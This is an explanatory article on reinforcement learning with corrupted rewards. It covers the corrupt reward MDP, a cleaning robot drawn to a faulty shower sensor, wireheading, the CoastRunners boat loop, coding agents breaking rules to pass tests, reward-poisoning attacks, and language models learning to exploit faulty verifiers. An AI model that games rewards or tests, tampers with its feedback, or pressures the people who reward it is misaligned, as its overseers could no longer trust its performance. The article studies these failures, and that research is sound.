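# Reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards: why an agent that sees only the reward of its own state fails

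## Learning from reward, and how a reward signal can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, its surroundings, called the environment, change in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many steps, the agent shifts towards behaviour that has brought more reward. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way.

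Reinforcement learning depends on the reward being right. Reward corruption makes it systematically wrong, so that every time the agent is in a particular situation, it receives a high reward where its designers would have given a low one, or the reverse. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues at the Australian National University and the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard formal treatment.

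### The ordinary problem

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an agent's goal as choosing a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent can see which state it is in.

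For example, a cleaning robot might work in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a shower room. The state is the room it is in. At each step it can choose the kitchen or the shower, and if it chooses the room it is already in, it stays there. Every move succeeds, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. The kitchen gives a reward of 0.8 because there is always something to wipe there, and the hall and the shower give 0. The robot starts in the hall.

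How good is it to go to the kitchen and stay there? The robot collects 0.8 at every step for ever, and the plain sum is infinite, as it would also be for a robot collecting 0.1 for ever. The standard way round this is to discount. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the discounted return from step t as

r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes more far-sighted. Barto's reason for discounting is modest: it is mathematically the simplest way to handle an interaction with no fixed end. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward is worth ten times its size, so the kitchen policy has a return of 8.

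The robot does not know any of this at the start. It has to find out, and one classic way of finding out is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which lands it in a new state s′ with a reward r, it corrects one entry:

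Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the table's highest entry for the new state.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and observes a reward of 0.8, so its entry for that move rises to 0.4. It then stays in the kitchen for two steps, which raises the entry for staying there to 0.4 and then to 0.78. The next time it goes from the hall to the kitchen, the entry for that move rises to 0.951, because the update now includes the discounted value of staying in the kitchen. If the robot keeps trying every action and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the entries settle at their correct values.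 From the hall, these are 8 for going to the kitchen and 7.2 for going to the shower (one step with no reward, then the kitchen).

A learner loses reward while trying every action, and regret measures that loss. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper on ordinary MDPs, defines regret as the expected loss from following the learner's policies instead of the optimal one. Suppose the robot spends its first ten steps exploring, four of them in the kitchen, and the next ninety in the kitchen. It has missed six kitchen steps, so its regret over the hundred steps is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Regret here adds up rewards without discounting. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

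### Two jobs for one number

In the flat, the figure of 0.8 sets cleaning the kitchen as the robot's task and would be used to score the robot. It is also the data from which the robot learns. In *REALab*, a DeepMind report on agents that can interfere with their own feedback, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the first role evaluation and the second feedback. The evaluation is part of the task, and the agent cannot alter it. The feedback has to reach the agent through some physical process, which the agent may be able to affect.

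Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, which Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption. This is reasonable in a simulated game with a correctly written score. It is a much stronger assumption outside a simulator because, as Amodei and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), even something as abstract as the score in a board game must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors.

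A designer can have good reason to give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) did so deliberately in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, which distinguishes the designer's objective reward from the internal reward that the agent maximises and calls equating the two "confounding". In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid of dead-end corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. The designer's objective is for the bird to eat worms. When rewarded only for eating them, the bird ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. It ate about one every 13 steps when it was also rewarded for actions it had not tried recently.

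So a learner with limited abilities can do better on the true reward by learning from a different one. But Sorg and colleagues knew the true reward, and they picked the internal reward by checking how many worms the agent got with each candidate. When a reward is corrupted, nobody has chosen how it differs from the true reward, and the agent has no measure of the true reward to check it against.

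### Four ways for the reward to be wrong

Everitt and colleagues open with four cases. Only the first is a report of something that happened.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

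The game awarded points exactly as its rules prescribe, and circling was a good policy for getting them. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to make the real goal easier to learn. Some shaping rewards are harmless because the agent gains a bonus for reaching a better position and loses it on leaving, so a closed loop earns nothing. In the lagoon, however, the agent earned points from the same targets on every lap.

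Similar gaps occur in current systems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark that gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule.

The second case is invented. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or triggers a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory), and that it then receives the maximum reward. This is easy to put into the flat. Leave everything as it was, except that the robot now reads 1 in the shower, where the true reward is still 0. Q-learning will settle on these values for the first move from the hall:

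| First move from the hall | Sensor works everywhere | Sensor fails in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| To the kitchen | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| To the shower | 7.2 | 10.0 |

The 9.8 is the estimated value of spending one step in the kitchen and then moving to the shower for good, so the fault has spoiled the robot's estimate for the kitchen too, although the kitchen sensor works perfectly. The robot therefore stands in the shower and loses 0.8 of true reward at every step, or 80 over a hundred steps. No policy could do better on the rewards it observes, so more training will not help. As Everitt and colleagues note, Q-learning in the limit finds the policy that maximises observed reward.

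In the third case, called wireheading, an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. Unlike the robot in the shower, which may simply have wandered in, this agent causes the corruption itself. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* traces the word to neuroscience, where it means direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. They worry most about systems in which a human supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

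The fourth case has no reward sensor. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a human supervisor who knows the true reward, infers that reward from what the supervisor does, and tries to maximise it. If the agent systematically misreads the supervisor's action in one state as a wish to stay there, it will conclude that the state is much more desirable than it is. For example, the supervisor might always stop in the hall to answer the telephone, and the agent might take this as a wish to be in the hall. The conference version by Everitt and colleagues describes the same case for inverse reinforcement learning in general, so the problem does not depend on the cooperative setting.

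A badly chosen score, a wet sensor, a hijacked channel and a misread gesture all make the observed reward a biased estimate of the true one. Their errors do not cancel out on average, as ordinary random noise does. A thousand readings in the shower average 1, although the true reward there is 0. Each lap of the lagoon raises the score again, and the agent takes each telephone call in the hall as further evidence that the hall is a good place to be. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the reward corruption problem as learning to optimise the true reward function, at least approximately, "in spite of potentially corrupt reward data".

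All four cases can go under one heading because the agent cannot tell them apart. It gets a high number in some state and cannot tell from the number whether a programmer, a short circuit or its own meddling put it there. This broad definition seems to me right for studying what a learner can work out from its rewards, though it is a poor guide to which fault an engineer should look for first. One reason to separate the cases is that their remedies differ. The boat race presumably needs a better scoring rule, and the shower a waterproof sensor. Kumar and colleagues exclude errors like the one in the boat race. They assume that the designers have specified the task accurately and study only what happens to the feedback afterwards.

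### Where the question came from

Earlier theoretical work had focused on the hijacked channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a programmable device that lets an agent alter all its observations before it receives them. At first the box leaves them unchanged. Their idealised agents are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI.

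A reward-maximising agent of this type will set the box to output the maximum reward, 1, forever. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of more than P. Not using it gives less than P r̄ + (1 − P), a bound that assumes the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that can get 0.8 without using the box will switch, at the latest, when P passes about 83 percent.

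Ring and Orseau looked at three other agents. One seeks a fixed goal and one tries to predict its observations correctly, and both end up using the box. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, avoids using it constantly, because the box would cut it off from the world it tries to learn about. But this agent has no other task, so it would not help someone who wants a kitchen cleaned. Ring and Orseau also mention in passing, five years before the boat example, that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to turn in circles.

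Amodei and colleagues widened the subject in 2016 by listing several general sources of what they called "reward hacking", of which tampering was only one. A cleaning robot that loses reward for every mess it sees can close its eyes. If the designers notice that offices where more bleach is used are cleaner, and reward the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Neither failure requires much intelligence, and Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures come from general causes rather than from individual designers' carelessness. Everitt and colleagues call this paper the notable exception to the earlier focus on wireheading.

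The 2017 paper added a model in which one can prove things. It extends the MDP with a rule for how true rewards turn into observed ones, and it changes the definition of regret. The agent sees only observed reward, but its regret is the true reward it fails to collect, compared with an agent that knows exactly which environment it is in. The paper judges the agent by its regret in the worst environment it might face, given what it knows beforehand. The robot in the shower has no regret when regret is measured in observed reward, but its regret is close to the maximum under the new definition.

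## The corrupt reward MDP, in which each state reports only on itself

Everitt and colleagues add only a corruption function to the ordinary MDP and call the result a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP. They mark true quantities with a dot and observed ones with a hat. Here are the parts, with the robot's flat as the example. The kitchen reward is now 0.6 instead of 0.8.

| Part | What it is | In the flat |
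|---|---|---|
| S | A finite set of states | Hall, kitchen, shower |
| A | A finite set of actions | Choose the kitchen, choose the shower |
| R | A finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1 | 0, 0.6 and 1 |
| T | The transition function: the probability of landing in each state after an action | Always 0 or 1 |
| Ṙ | The true reward function, with one reward for each state | Hall 0, kitchen 0.6, shower 0 |
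| C | The corruption function: for a state and a true reward, the reward the agent observes | Hall and kitchen: the true reward. Shower: 1, whatever the true reward |

The observed reward in a state s is then

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In the kitchen this gives C(kitchen, 0.6) = 0.6, and in the shower C(shower, 0) = 1. If we replace the true reward function with the observed one and keep the states, actions and transitions, we get the observed MDP. It is an ordinary MDP, and all the robot's data come from it. The environment also generates a true reward at every step, but the robot's history contains only states, actions and observed rewards, and its policy picks the next action from that history alone.

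Rewards here depend only on the state, but a state can include the action the agent just took. For example, if wiping the kitchen should earn more than standing in it, "kitchen, just wiped" can be a separate state.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler version that gives each state two numbers, a true reward and an observed one, and calls the state corrupt when they differ. Everitt and colleagues note that their own model could also take this form. Their corruption function carries a little more information, because it also specifies what the agent would have observed if the true reward had been different. For example, if a sensor is stuck at 1 in a room whose true reward is 1, the two numbers agree even though the sensor is broken.

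### Why regret counts true reward

Let Ġ(μ, π, t) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect to collect in the CRMDP μ up to time t, from a given starting state. The regret of π is

Reg(μ, π, t) = max Ġ(μ, π′, t) − Ġ(μ, π, t)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′, including the one that somebody who knew where the sensor fails would pick. The worst-case regret is the largest regret the agent suffers in any member of the class of CRMDPs it might face.

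Two flats with different true rewards can produce the same observed MDP. In the first, the shower sensor is broken, as in the table. In the second, every sensor works and the designers want the robot in the shower, scrubbing tiles for a true reward of 1. In both flats, the robot reads 0.6 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Over a hundred steps, a robot that settles in the shower has a regret of 60 in the first flat and 0 in the second. A robot that settles in the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the first and 40 in the second.

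Regret counts true reward. If it counted observed reward, the corruption would not matter, and any good learner for ordinary MDPs would solve the problem. Counting true reward distinguishes the two flats, but the robot cannot calculate its own regret, because its history is the same whether its regret is 60 or 0.

### One arrow into each reward

An observation graph has an arrow from state A to state B when the agent can observe B's reward while in A. The arrows don't represent movement. The robot can walk from the kitchen to the shower, but it learns nothing about the shower's reward until it arrives.

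In a CRMDP the graph consists of loops. Each state has one arrow, which starts and ends at that state, so the only arrow into the shower's reward runs from the shower. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". (Graphs with arrows between different states belong to decoupled feedback, which a later section takes up.)

To find out that the reading of 1 in the shower is false, the robot would need an observation that differs depending on whether the true reward there is 0 or 1. A second visit to the shower gives 1 again, because the reading passes through the same corruption function. A reading in the kitchen depends on the kitchen's true reward and on what the sensor does in the kitchen, neither of which depends on the shower. The robot's movements reveal the transition function, which contains no rewards. The robot has no other data, so it cannot distinguish a true reward of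 1 that is reported correctly from a true reward of 0 that is corrupted to 1.

The agent observes a state's reward only in that state, so it has no other observation to show that a corrupt reward is too high or too low. The two errors have different effects, because a reward-maximising agent moves away from states with low observed rewards and towards states with high ones. It will therefore seek out an overstated reward and stay with it.

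*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes the same problem as a game. A player has two buttons, one of which pays a point each round, and a scorekeeper announces what each press paid. After four rounds the announcements flip. Either the buttons have swapped and the scorekeeper is honest, or the buttons are unchanged and the scorekeeper now announces the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same announcements in every later round, so more presses can't show the player which is true. One independent check of what a later round really paid would, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying keeps lying.

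The argument assumes that the robot has no prior knowledge linking the rooms. If its designers had told it that neighbouring states have similar true rewards, a reading in the kitchen would be evidence about the shower. Mancuso and colleagues rely on an assumption of this kind, but it is not part of the CRMDP's definition.

### The shower with a discount of 0.9

Once the robot is in a room, the choice of where to stay looks like this:

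| Policy | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen for ever | 6 | 6 |
| Stay in the shower for ever | 10 | 0 |

Q-learning uses the rewards in the observed column. Suppose its entry for staying in the shower starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The entry is 0.5 after one step there, 0.975 after two, and about 9.94 after a hundred. It converges to 10, the solution of x = 1 + 0.9x. At 10, the correction term in the update is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the algorithm measures no error even though the robot earns no true reward in the shower.

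The table's figure of 6 for the kitchen is the value of staying there forever. The Q-learning entry for staying one more step settles at 9.6 because it includes the later move to the shower. The entry for moving to the shower immediately is 10, so the robot chooses to move.

The algorithm is working correctly. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) lists three conditions for its success besides thorough exploration and a suitable step size: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and fixed rules for rewards and transitions. The flat's observed MDP meets all three, just as an uncorrupted one would, so the convergence theorem guarantees that the robot will learn to stand in the shower.

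A different discount factor would not help. According to the rewards the robot observes, staying put is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) in the kitchen and 1/(1 − γ) in the shower, so the shower looks better for every γ in [0, 1).

### Hidden states, missing rewards and bad scoring rules

Several other models of an agent that lacks information are easy to confuse with the CRMDP. The oldest is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a model in which an MDP drives the environment but the agent cannot use the underlying state directly to choose its actions. A robot in the dark that cannot tell the kitchen from the shower has this problem, but it can make progress by combining clues, such as a dripping tap or a tiled floor. The robot in the CRMDP knows that it is in the shower but does not know the true reward of being there.

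*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) formulates reward corruption as a POMDP. The agent receives an "implemented reward" that depends on its observations, while the "intended reward" depends on the hidden state. Because the agent optimises only the implemented reward, better inference about the hidden state would help it collect more of that reward rather than the intended one.

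A reward can also be missing without being false. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, to model this case. It joins two processes, an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. The environment generates a reward r at every step, but the agent receives a proxy reward that depends on r, the monitor's state and the agent's monitoring action. The proxy is either a number or ⊥, which stands for "unobservable". The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of the environment's rewards, seen and unseen, and the monitor's rewards, which can represent a penalty for monitoring.

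*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) simulates a robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot gains 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it can ask to see its reward, which loses it 0.2; otherwise it sees ⊥ instead of the reward. The best policy is to water the plants properly and never ask, but the robot has to ask to learn this. A version that learned to predict rewards from the ones it had seen soon stopped asking, while a version that treated every ⊥ as zero kept asking all the time.

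As defined, the monitor could return any number, including a false one, in which case it would act much like a corruption function. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by assuming a truthful monitor, which either reveals the true reward or hides it. The agent can therefore trust every number it sees, and when it sees ⊥ it knows that the reward is hidden. After enough attempts, it assumes the worst about any reward it has never observed. If the shower gave ⊥ instead of 1, a robot following this rule would end up in the kitchen. The rule doesn't apply when the shower gives a false 1, because the robot can't distinguish it from a true reward.

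A badly written reward function, like the one in the boat race, is harder to classify. Africa and Ting distinguish such cases from wireheading because, they argue, better rules cannot fix the problem when an agent controls its own reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, also list wireheading and misspecified reward functions separately.

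The CRMDP models a short-circuited sensor and a badly designed reward in the same way, with a corruption function that describes how the observed reward differs from the true reward but not why. For the boat race, the true reward could be the boat's finishing position, and the corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop through the lagoon. The cause matters little until someone adds a second source of information. A working sensor in the kitchen that could measure the shower might expose the short circuit, but a second copy of the boat game's scoring program would not help, because it would award the same points for the same laps.

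### Where the model stops

Everitt and colleagues list three of the model's assumptions among their open questions: it has finitely many states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the corruption in each state never changes.

Given enough time, an agent can visit every state in a finite world and keep a separate record for each. This can be impractical even in a small world. Mohammedalamen and Bowling calculate that a table for the plant-watering grid would have to cover more than 10¹⁸ states. An agent in such a world must estimate the reward of a new state from similar states it has already visited. A false reading can then distort its estimates for other states, and true readings from nearby states might correct a false one. The CRMDP models neither effect.

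The assumption of a known state matters because the agent must assign each observed reward to a state. If the robot's location sensor failed as well, the robot might record the shower's reading of 1 under "kitchen", and its records would be false even if its reward sensor were correct. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) relaxes this assumption. At each step, with some probability, an adversary replaces the next state that the learner observes, and the same can happen to the reward. Because these faults occur at random, a learner that keeps returning to a state also gets genuine readings there, whereas the robot never gets a genuine reading in the shower.

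Fixed corruption can include wireheading, in which the agent changes its own sensor. The usual method is to make the change part of the state. If the robot can cut a wire, the flat has six states instead of three, and "kitchen, wire cut" has a true reward of 0.6 and an observed reward of 1. Wireheading then means moving to a state where the wire is cut. This works only if the robot can tell that the wire is cut, since otherwise part of its state is hidden. It also works rather badly for a sensor that decays over months, because the state would have to include the date and the robot would never be in the same state twice. Kumar and colleagues later proposed a separate model, the corrupt feedback MDP, for agents whose own actions can corrupt their feedback.

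## Why methods that tolerate noisy rewards do not help

Reinforcement learning often works even when sensors drift, users click on the wrong thing and graders make mistakes. Many researchers have studied how to make it work when some of the rewards are wrong, and several of their results are strong. But their guarantees assume that the learner gets enough correct readings from a state to outweigh the wrong ones, and in the shower example it gets none.

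### Three models of a wrong reward

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, split each observed reward into three parts:

observed reward = true reward + corruption + noise

The noise that these methods tolerate is random and averages zero. If a room has a true reward of 0.2 and a sensor reads 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability, the average of a hundred readings will typically be within about 0.01 of the truth (0.1 divided by the square root of 100). Q-learning with a small step size does this averaging automatically, because each entry in its table blends many past rewards. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward channel of this kind.

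Corruption need not average to zero, so the contamination model from robust statistics instead limits how often it happens. At each step the learner receives a genuine reward with probability 1 − ε and any value an adversary chooses with probability ε. Suppose the sensor in the room would otherwise always read 0.2, but the adversary replaces one reading in ten with a 1. As readings accumulate, the mean converges to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The median stays at 0.2 because nine readings in ten are still 0.2. If the adversary injected a million instead of 1, the mean would rise to about 100,000 and the median would not change.

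In the budget model, the adversary can now choose when to corrupt the reward as well as what to inject, but its changes must total no more than a budget C.

### Robust averaging in Q-learning

A median works in that room because the genuine readings are all the same. Genuine rewards usually vary, and Q-learning needs their mean, which can differ from their median. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values before averaging.

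Their algorithm keeps a list of the rewards it has observed for each state-action pair. Each time a pair recurs, the algorithm adds the new reward to that pair's list and splits the list in half. It uses the first half to set a lower and an upper cut-off, then averages the values in the second half that fall between them. This usually gives a good estimate, but trimming can fail on an unlucky sample, so the algorithm also checks the estimate against a threshold, which is the largest plausible mean reward plus an allowance for error that shrinks as data accumulate. An estimate beyond the threshold counts as 0. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the estimate in place of the latest reward in the usual Q-learning update.

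The guarantee needs several assumptions. Fewer than half the samples may be corrupt (ε < 1/2), and the learner must know ε or an upper limit on it. It must keep visiting every state and action. Genuine rewards may vary a great deal, but their variance must be finite. After T samples, the largest error in the table is then, with high probability, at most of the order of

1/√T + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

Here σ limits the size and spread of the genuine rewards, and λ is the share of time the learner spends on the pair it visits least. The formula omits constants, logarithms and some factors on the first term. Only the first term shrinks with more data. With 1 percent of samples corrupt, √ε is 0.1. The formula does not depend on the size of the injected values, so an adversary gains nothing by injecting a million rather than a thousand.

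Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ). Their own bound is larger by a factor of 1/λ, which would make corruption more harmful for rarely visited pairs. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* removes that factor by collecting a long batch of samples before each update of the table. In a simulation with 100 states, the adversary replaced between 0.1 and 1 percent of rewards with −1,000,000. The batched algorithm still came close to the correct values, but ordinary Q-learning did not.

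Maity and Mitra point out that if genuine rewards do not vary, a plain median recovers each true reward without error once the learner has visited every pair often enough for most of its samples to be genuine. Rewards in a CRMDP do not vary either, so it seems ideal for this method.

### Language models that learn from wrong verdicts

Much of the recent experimental evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program called a verifier scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average. Verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) and reject right ones (false negatives).

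In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. They reversed test results at random during training, then evaluated the model on 90 other problems using correct results. In the main series, an error reversed every test result for every answer to a problem. At error rates up to 20 percent, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 reached without errors. The score fell by about 2 points at 30 percent and substantially at 40 percent and above. The experiment is small, and the confidence interval at 20 percent includes a loss of 2.9 points.

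The model could still learn because a complete reversal flips the direction of the learning signal without changing its size. If reversals happen with probability p, the average signal is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one. When p is 20 percent, 60 percent of the signal remains and it points the right way, but when p is 50 percent the average signal is zero.

Errors that change which answers in a group look better than others did more damage. These are the final scores at an error rate of 10 percent:

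| What each error reverses | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results for all answers to the problem | 0.883 |
| One test's result for all answers | 0.881 |
| All three results for one answer | 0.863 |
| One test's result for one answer | 0.852 |

The last three rows average only two training runs each.

Other experiments show that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76 percent on a mathematics test when the verifier made no errors and 72 percent when it reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verifier reversed 30 percent. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

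For random errors, the sign of J predicts the direction of learning, where J is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. A model should learn if J is positive, drift if it is zero and get worse if it is negative. Plesner and colleagues' factor of 1 − 2p is J when both rates equal p.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, which they note does not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They came closer to that case when they replaced the tests with a language model as judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, although the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and they did not establish what the model trained with the smaller judge had learned to exploit.

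### Adversaries with a budget

In the budget model, the standard result is a limit on regret. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner can keep its regret over T episodes to the order of

√T + C

and that it does not have to know C in advance. They count regret in uncorrupted reward, as Everitt and colleagues do. Their method runs several learners side by side, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption.

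The rewards are scaled so that one episode is worth at most 1. Over T = 10,000 episodes, √T is 100, so an adversary with a budget C of 50 raises the limit only from 100 to 150, ignoring constants. Earlier limits were much weaker. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) multiplied √T by C, which gives 5,000 for the same adversary before any other terms. The newer limit has the best possible dependence on C, because a known lower bound matches it.

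The opposite question about the budget model is how much an attacker must change rewards to make a learner do what the attacker wants. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) answers it for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. The attacker picks a target policy and changes rewards to make the learner follow it. An MDP counts as attackable if the learner ends up following the target policy in nearly all episodes while the average amount of change per episode falls towards zero.

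Such an attack has to make the alternatives look worse while leaving the target policy's own rewards alone, or the attacker would have to keep changing rewards after the learner had adopted that policy. The attacker then changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, and a learner that believes the false rewards deviates less and less often. Such an attack is not always possible, because actions share features and a change to one action's reward can force a change to another's. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether it is possible by solving an optimisation problem, which looks for rewards that keep the target policy's rewards as they are and make every alternative worse by as large a margin as possible. The MDP is attackable exactly when the largest achievable margin is above zero.

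They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, using linear approximations learned by a neural network. In one task, the attacker wanted a two-legged running robot to run backwards. When the test predicted that an attack would succeed, the learner adopted the attacker's goal in 97 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases. The same task could get either prediction, depending on the approximation, so the prediction applies to the approximation and does not guarantee anything about the original task.

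Even a "robust" label would be little comfort to the owner of the cleaning robot. It means that an attacker must change the rewards by a total amount that grows in proportion to time. A short-circuited sensor does this without any effort from an attacker, because it changes the reward in the shower by 1 at every step.

### A sensor that is wrong every time

Every reading in the shower is 1, so the median and the trimmed mean are as wrong as the plain mean. An estimate of 1 also passes Maity and Mitra's threshold, which must be high enough to allow the largest genuine rewards. The lack of variation is not a warning sign either, since the working sensor in the kitchen reads 0.6 every time.

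The assumption ε < 1/2 fails. The algorithm estimates each state's reward from a separate list of samples, so most samples in every list must be genuine. Suppose the robot has spent 10 of its first 1,000 steps in the shower. Only 1 percent of its rewards are wrong, which would do little harm if the errors were spread over the flat, but all ten are in the shower's list and make up the whole of it. The contamination model rules this out because a coin toss, independent of the learner's position, determines when the adversary can corrupt a reward. In the flat, corruption depends on the robot's position, which the robot chooses by following the reward.

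Robust averaging would help with a milder fault. If the shower short-circuited the sensor on three visits in ten, the median reading would be 0, which is correct, but at six visits in ten it would be 1, which is wrong.

The budget model has no such limit on how often one state's reward can be corrupted, but its regret guarantee becomes uninformative. Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding up corruption. The first counts the largest change to any action's reward in each round, even if the learner takes a different action. The second counts only the change to the action the learner takes. The broken shower adds 1 at every step by the first measure, even while the robot is still in the kitchen, but by the second it adds 1 only at steps when the robot is in the shower. A robot that stays in the shower for T steps has C = T by either measure. The resulting regret limit, √T + T, is more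 than any policy can lose, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the loss over T steps is at most T.

A better algorithm can't tighten the limit in general. Liu and colleagues cite lower bounds that grow in proportion to C for linear bandits, a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks an action and its situation never changes.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, make the same criticism of budget models, that the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes if even one state is fully adversarial in every episode. They avoid this growth when the adversary controls the transitions at a few fixed steps. Their solution does not transfer to the shower example because their learner always observes the losses that count towards its regret.

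Assuming a small budget could even make matters worse. Suppose the robot assumes that the changes to its rewards add up to at most 10. After a hundred readings of 1 in the shower, it will conclude that the true rewards there added up to at least 90. This would be correct if the assumption held, because an adversary with a limited budget has to stop eventually. But the short circuit keeps changing the reward, so the robot becomes more confident in a false reward the longer it stays.

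Language models have the same difficulty when a verifier's errors depend on what an answer looks like. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to the verifier. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. When the verifier accepted every answer that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a correct verifier, according to the figures Gupta and Joshi give. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number as its output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with that word but mostly still calculated properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent.

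The error rate at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. Random errors occur at a fixed rate, whereas a model can learn to produce the answers that a faulty verifier wrongly accepts. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether above or below it. Accepting wrong answers on only one side halved the accepted range but made the result worse, probably because the model learned to over- or underestimate.

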